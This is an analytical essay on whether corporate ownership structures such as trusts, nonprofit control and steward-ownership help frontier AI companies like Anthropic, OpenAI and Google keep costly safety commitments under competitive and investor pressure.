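OpenAI's structure may matter here, though nobody has tested it. Since October 2025, the directors of OpenAI Group have had to ignore shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety, so they could not lawfully loosen a safeguard merely to win back customers from a rival. They could still loosen it, usually without needing to mention money, by arguing that the rival had already raised the danger and that OpenAI would do more good by staying in the lead.

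### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google is the comparison case because it has no mission guardians. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly asked that their technology not be used for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee its use. Google never published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal form. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought, among other ideas, the kind of structure non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff that spring that Google had ended the talks.

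Google had made no public promise of independence to DeepMind, so the case doesn't show whether a company kept a commitment. It does show the effect of ownership structure more clearly than any of the Anthropic or OpenAI cases. Google owned all the shares and supplied the money, including £1.1 billion in debt that it wrote off in 2019. The founders had no votes or veto and could only threaten to leave. Founders who want a purpose lock therefore need to create it before they sell, while the buyer could still lose the deal by refusing.

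### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. About 4,000 employees had already signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse. That October it also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

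The second reason makes it hard to say how much Google gave up for its principles. Even so, for a few years Google turned away military business it could have pursued, although it was an ordinary profit-seeking company with no trust, foundation or stated public benefit. Its staff could make it do so because they were hard to replace.

Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and another Google executive wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later Google won a defence contract the same size as Anthropic's. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) describes such reversals as part of a wider pattern and concludes that technology companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines".

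Google could drop the pledge without a shareholder vote because it was a page on the company's website. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and could have kept the pledge even if every other investor objected. Their control protected Google from outside pressure, as founder control is supposed to do, but Google still dropped the pledge. Anthropic's founders have since acquired a similar majority.

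### What three companies can show

| Commitment | Pressure | Outcome | Documented role of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Cost and effort | Kept in 2025, after narrowing the security standard | None known |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Rivals; no regulation | Withdrawn in 2026, before it fell due | Board approved; trust had only a right to be consulted |
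| Anthropic: no mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Government ultimatum | Kept in February 2026 | None known; Amodei refused |
| Anthropic: restricted release of Mythos Preview | Lost sales | Restraint for about two months, without a clear prior promise | None known |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of computing power for safety | Scarce chips | Reportedly broken within a year | Nonprofit board had control but is not known to have acted |
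| OpenAI: safeguards, unless a rival releases a risky model | Rivals | Conditional from April 2025; use unclear | Mission-only duty since October 2025, untested |
| DeepMind: a separate legal form | Google's wish for control | Refused in 2021; never a public promise | Decisive: Google owned all the shares |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Military demand; rivals | Kept for some years, deleted in 2025 | None; staff won it and management removed it |

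Three companies and eight cases are too few to estimate how much a structure changes the odds that a company keeps its commitments. The table also includes only cases that became public. It would miss it if Anthropic's trustees had privately talked an executive out of a release, or if a manager had dropped a plan because the OpenAI Foundation might object.

The founders who chose unusual structures probably cared more about safety to begin with, so even good conduct is hard to credit to the structure. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and places OpenAI and Google DeepMind with it at the top. Google DeepMind, an ordinary subsidiary, thus ranks near two companies with special structures and, by implication, above others. The grades cover published policies and practices more than whether companies kept promises that required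 sacrifice, so they are only weak evidence that structure makes little difference.

A special structure does not guarantee that a company will keep an expensive promise, since OpenAI apparently broke one under a nonprofit board and Anthropic withdrew one while its trust was in place. A company can also keep such a promise for a time without a special structure, as Google did after 2018. In most of the cases, executives, staff or officials changed the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that special structures may fail to constrain these people because such structures mostly guard against shareholders, while the bigger threat to a private AI company's mission may come from the groups around it.

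None of the eight cases includes an open disagreement in which executives wanted to release a model and the trustees, or the directors they elected, either stopped them or backed down. Such a disagreement would be better evidence.

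## Whether competition defeats any ownership structure

Trustees could win an open disagreement over a release and still fail if the people who supply the company's money, chips and engineers then took them elsewhere. Pessimists expect this, and think competition will defeat any ownership structure, however well its lawyers drafted it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Building frontier models, the most capable AI systems, takes vast amounts of outside capital.
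2. Those who supply money, chips and skilled work can withhold them.
3. People with formal control will therefore give way to them.
4. Rivals without such limits move faster and win customers from anyone who slows down.
5. Even stewards who care only about the mission may conclude that it requires staying in front.

If all five are true, a protective structure either yields to competitive pressure or leaves its company unable to compete. A foundation with unlimited money of its own could ignore investors, but it would still have to worry about rivals.

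### The cost of staying at the frontier

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) discussed who could compete at the frontier. They put the computing cost of training a new model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection that it would reach $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years.

Steward-owned companies raise money on a different scale. Purpose, the network around the Purpose Foundation, says it has "activated" an estimated €250 million for them. The figure excludes money that companies raised without Purpose's help, so the true total is larger.

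Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the listing brought in another $81.3 billion and a private sale of shares $26 billion, though some of the listing money may have gone to existing shareholders who sold. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion from three companies. It raised another $11 billion in November, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

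| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purpose: investment for steward-owned companies | €250 million |
| Anthropic: raised before its listing | $141 billion |
| Anthropic: listing and private sale, November 2026 | $107 billion |
| Anthropic: computing commitments | About $800 billion |
| OpenAI: Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, February 2026 | $110 billion |
| OpenAI: November 2026 | $11 billion |
| OpenAI: computing commitments, as Altman described them in November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years |

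At $1.20 to the euro, Anthropic has raised about 800 times as much as Purpose has activated for all its companies. The $800 billion figure comes from Mowshowitz, and Parekh (2026) also gives it in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, which is presumably part of the $800 billion.

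But Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion when it filed, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A developer with paying customers may need much less outside capital than these totals suggest.

That objection is stronger for Anthropic today than for companies trying to follow it. Anthropic's commitments equal about six times the cash it held, or twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and suppliers would hardly have signed such contracts with a company that had no money or customers. A steward-owned developer starting now would have to raise tens of billions before it could rely on sales. The need for outside capital is therefore greatest early on, when founders are also choosing their company's structure.

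### Suppliers who are also shareholders

A company that buys chips from one firm, rents data centres from another and raises money from a third can play them off against each other. At the leading AI developers, the same firms often do more than one of these things:

| Supplier | Investment | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion in OpenAI; a stake in Anthropic with a 12 per cent ceiling | Up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity to Anthropic; a partnership with OpenAI |
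| Google | About 14 per cent of Anthropic, with a 15 per cent ceiling | Chips and computing capacity to Anthropic |
| Nvidia | $30 billion in OpenAI; a commitment of $10 billion to Anthropic | Chips |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion in Anthropic | 2 gigawatts of chips to Anthropic from 2027 |
| Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix | Stakes in Anthropic | Memory and other chips |

The Google and Nvidia figures for Anthropic come from Fortune (2026), and the AMD deal comes from the trade publication Forkast. The memory makers' investment comes from an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

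Some suppliers also lend money. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, and that the 9 per cent interest is added to the balance instead of being paid in cash. Without repayments, a balance of $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Debt like this gives Anthropic a reason to keep revenue growing even if no shareholder asks it to.

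If a supplier that is also an investor lost confidence in a company, it could withhold money and computing power at the same time. In 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that rates companies for investors, wanted Anthropic's prospectus to include a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029, and expected a lower share price without one.

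Anthropic's suppliers also depend on it, however. Fortune valued Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion in June 2026, so Google would damage its own investment by denying the company chips. Amazon's and Google's stakes are capped, and each can expect the other to take any business it refuses. Forkast reports that even Musk's SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, rents its Colossus data centre to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

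Investors do bargain over terms. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November round and got $1.25 trillion, 11 per cent less. That was still almost 50 per cent above its valuation early in the year, and the dispute was apparently over price rather than control of the company. Investors used their power more directly when they made part of OpenAI's earlier funding depend on removing the profit cap. They can therefore withhold capital a developer needs, but they have seldom needed to, and each investor's threat to do so carries less weight when the developer has more investors.

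### Amoral drift

Scholars of corporate governance have a name for the way formal control yields to commercial pressure. "Amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, is the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains how it happens:

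1. A bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company because running it in a "dirty" way would earn more.
2. Each small shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and accepts.
3. Directors foresee this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves, so that no bidder can oust them.
4. Even when there is no bidder, directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

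Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it stays clean and $110 if it adopts a dirty strategy that does $20 of damage per share to other people. Shareholders who cared about the damage as much as about money would, if they decided together, reject a takeover bid from a buyer who plans the dirty strategy. But a shareholder who owns one share in a million and decides alone gives up $10 by refusing to sell, and the refusal almost certainly doesn't prevent the damage.

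Hart and Zingales's remedies all take power away from shareholders, through charter clauses, shares with unequal votes or boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited shareholders' power. A hostile bidder can't buy Anthropic while its founders hold a majority of the general votes and agree to refuse the bid, and OpenAI Group can't be sold without the OpenAI Foundation's approval.

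The Harvard chapter argues that staff and suppliers who hold shares are a bigger threat to the mission than ordinary shareholders. Employees paid only a salary and suppliers owed money usually prefer a stable company, because they lose if it fails and gain little if it booms. Holding shares makes big risks more attractive to them. Start-ups have little cash and can't borrow from banks, so they pay in shares and create this pressure when they are least able to avoid it. Anthropic's 5,300 employees now hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average.

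The chapter considers two ways to change these incentives:

- A company could give staff more shares if it met safety targets over, say, three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and the worst harms might appear long after the shares had been paid out.
- It could raise money through unusual debt, such as bonds it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. The cash would let it pay staff without giving them equity, but few investors want such bonds.

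Anthropic now has enough money to pay more of its wages in cash instead of shares. It would still have to persuade engineers to accept this while rivals offered shares, so the remedy would work best if every developer adopted it.

Soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew a similar conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda, the first of its five lessons is that a company serious about its social purpose must "constrain the power of both investors and executives". The second is that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita allows that a structure that does so may be possible but thinks nobody has found one yet.

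Anthropic's listing follows only half of his first lesson, because it limits investors but gives the founders more power. NPR reports that dissolving the Long-Term Benefit Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder could block it. But Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model for a few months of extra tests.

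The theory explains OpenAI's 2023 crisis well, but it was developed partly to do so. It is weaker as a forecast because it sets no deadline for drift, so any company that keeps its commitments can be described as not having drifted yet. It also gives little weight to outside enforcement, which helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control in 2025. Pressure from staff and suppliers makes formal control less reliable, but formal control still has some value.

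### Rivals without limits

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects competition to test safety measures. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails when they face Chinese models that anyone can download and that answer almost any question. Anthropic also cited competition when it withdrew its promise to pause.

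Customers switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by its standards. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models did less well than rivals' in practical use, and to customers' objections to how one model handled their data. If a few months with a slightly weaker product can slow growth, a long voluntary delay would probably slow it far more.

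Yet companies with fewer limits have not pulled ahead, contrary to the argument. Forkast puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $10 million in early 2023 and $47 billion in May 2026, a period in which it had both its trust and the industry's most detailed safety policy. xAI gave up its benefit status by 2024 without gaining an obvious lead. Anthropic's limits may rarely have held it back, in which case its growth doesn't show that a company can succeed under limits that do. But it does show that investors and customers don't punish a company merely for having an unusual structure.

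### When the mission seems to require speed

Anthropic has always given a safety argument for competing. *Two Anthropics*, by Dubach, divides it into two claims. The first is that careful developers must stay at the frontier to have any influence there, and the second is that competition over safety will lead their rivals to raise their standards. Dubach thinks the first claim is holding up but the second conflicts with the company Anthropic has become. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless.

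This part of the pessimistic case differs from the rest because it doesn't depend on greed or weakness. Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a model. Let H be the harm the delay would prevent, L the extra harm if a careless rival takes the lead meanwhile, and C the profit the company would lose, all in dollars. Let w be the profit its controllers would give up to prevent one dollar of harm. They will delay if

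w(H − L) > C.

Rules on votes, profits and trustees are mostly attempts to raise w. If H is $10 billion, L is $4 billion and C is $3 billion, controllers who care only about profit have a w of zero and release the model at once. Controllers with a w of 0.4 also release it at once, because 0.4 × (H − L) is $2.4 billion, which is less than C. With a w of 1 the result is $6 billion and controllers delay, so an ownership structure that raises w from 0.4 to 1 changes the decision in this example.

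If L is $12 billion, the left side is negative for anyone who cares about harm at all, so nobody delays. The most devoted stewards are in the greatest hurry because they see speed as a way to prevent harm as well as to make money, so replacing them with even more devoted people would not lead to a delay.

Nobody can observe L, and this is the argument's weak point. L depends on how careless the rival is, how close behind it is and whether a pause would let it get ahead. A rival that is already level will release its model whatever the company does. The executives who estimate L also gain if it is high. Trustees could ask them to write down, before each model is ready, what evidence would persuade them to slow down. This would make it harder to use the same argument for every release, though it would not prove that a race was unnecessary.

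A company will find a high estimate of L convincing if it expects to lose unless its AI can help build the AI's successors, as Anthropic apparently does. So of the five premises, the claim about faithful stewards is the hardest to answer by changing who owns a company.

### Raising money without giving up control

Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation. ABC News noted that the public benefit corporations already listed, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all much smaller. Anthropic then held the largest IPO ever while giving public investors almost no control.

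This is good evidence that investors will supply capital without control, at least to a company growing this fast. It is less informative about steward-ownership, because the new shareholders accepted weak voting rights but kept an unlimited claim on profits. OpenAI's investors also accepted a nonprofit that appointed the board, but the cap on their returns was later removed. These cases suggest that AI investors care more about potential returns than about votes, which makes the asset lock and the profit cap harder to keep than independent trustees.

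Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more pessimistic about control. In his lecture slides (Gadinis, 2026), he describes the board of the capped-profit OpenAI as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it". OpenAI's planned listing would test whether public investors accept a nonprofit's control, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing.

### Staff and customers who value restraint

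Staff who can defeat a board by leaving can also protect the company's mission by threatening to leave if executives abandon it. A trusted structure might attract employees willing to do this, and customers who prefer a careful supplier. Google's staff showed in 2018 that such pressure can work even at a company without a purpose-first structure.

For Anthropic, the evidence is starting to point the other way. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Kreps told NPR that having so many multimillionaires on staff would raise "egos and sense of stakes". Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Those who have sold enough to live on can more easily afford to resign on principle, but also to ignore the company's problems and retire.

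No study separates the appeal of Anthropic's structure from that of its pay, its products or its founders' reputation. Recruitment may well give careful companies an advantage, but a trust with an impressive purpose could attract idealistic staff for years without restraining anyone. Their presence would reflect what they believe about the company and wouldn't show that the trust restrains it.

### Rules that bind every rival

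A rule that applied to every developer would reduce each one's cost of restraint. In the example above, suppose all companies had to delay together. L would fall towards zero, and C might fall to $1 billion because customers would have nowhere better to go. Controllers with a w of 0.4 would then choose to wait, since 0.4 × 10 is 4, which is more than C. Those with a w of zero would have to wait too because of the rule.

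Anthropic has asked for rules of this kind. In June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers that would include:

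- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported his earlier call for a slowdown, so backing for common rules doesn't require a special ownership structure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The charge deserves attention because established companies can absorb evaluation expenses and delays that would hurt a newcomer. But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent accidents, and most of the plan would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

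It is less clear what Anthropic would do alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept evaluators inside it regardless of what others do, while the rest of its pacing plan depends on the whole industry. Amodei went further in a speech on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The pause he announced at the end of November is consistent with that promise, though it covers only general releases.

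Common rules are hard to extend across national borders. An American law would not stop a Chinese developer, and an international agreement would need inspectors who could tell what each country was training. Among the companies they cover, though, common rules would weaken both the commercial and the moral excuse for haste. Ownership would still matter, because someone inside each company has to report risks honestly and decide whether to support or fight the next rule. The Harvard chapter argues that citizens who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

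### Steward-owned companies that use other developers' models

A company can sell AI products without training a frontier model. Ecosia, the steward-owned search engine, introduced a chatbot in 2023 that relied on OpenAI's technology. Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025. Lumo runs on Proton's own servers and uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. A non-profit foundation has been Proton's main shareholder since 2024, but founders and staff also own shares, so the company comes close to steward-ownership but does not meet the strict definition.

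Ecosia and Proton avoid needing tens of billions in capital by leaving the expensive work to others, on whom they then depend. A company in Ecosia's position has to accept its supplier's prices and safety decisions or find another supplier. Proton is less dependent, because nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded, though developers could stop publishing new ones.

This is a good solution for a company whose purpose is privacy or planting trees. Its stewards can decide what data to collect, which features to offer and where profits go, but they have no say over whether somebody trains a dangerous model. Steward-ownership is therefore compatible with making useful AI products, but these companies offer no evidence that it could survive at a developer that has to pay for its own frontier training.

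### A controlling share held for the public

Seger and colleagues briefly propose giving the public direct power over a frontier developer through a perpetual purpose trust that holds a golden share. The trust would be governed by a committee, either a representative sample of the public drawn by lot or a group elected by stakeholders. The golden share could outvote all other shares, making it much stronger than Ecosia's veto share, which can only block certain changes.

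Fried and Reiter's main complaint about self-appointed guardians is that they answer to nobody. The proposal would make an important improvement by making guardians partly accountable to the public. Guardians drawn by lot also wouldn't owe their seats to the founders or earlier trustees. Election is riskier because it depends on who counts as a stakeholder. If employees with valuable shares could vote, the committee might represent the people it was meant to restrain.

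A small, randomly chosen committee would often misrepresent the public. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a company to delay a model. A committee of 11 would have a majority against delay about one time in four. With 101 members this would happen about one time in fifty, but a group that size would struggle to examine confidential test results or act within days.

Members of the public would also have to rely on the company's staff to explain the risks, as OpenAI's part-time directors do. They might not want caution, and a committee worried about jobs, foreign rivals or chatbot prices could lawfully choose to develop AI faster.

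Another idea in the same paper deals better with the problem of expertise. Public officials such as state governors could nominate qualified candidates for the board, and a body drawn by lot would choose among them. Anthropic could fill vacancies on its trust this way without giving the public control of daily decisions. Founders and shareholders could still overrule the trustees by a vote, but doing so would be more embarrassing if the public had chosen the trustees than if they were colleagues.

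No form of the proposal would force investors to supply money or engineers to stay. If the committee blocked a profitable model, staff could leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The proposal would also be hard to introduce now, because existing shareholders would have to accept a share that could outvote them. OpenAI may offer an opening, because if it asks the attorneys general to relax its 2025 terms, they could demand in return that people outside the company choose some of the Foundation's directors.
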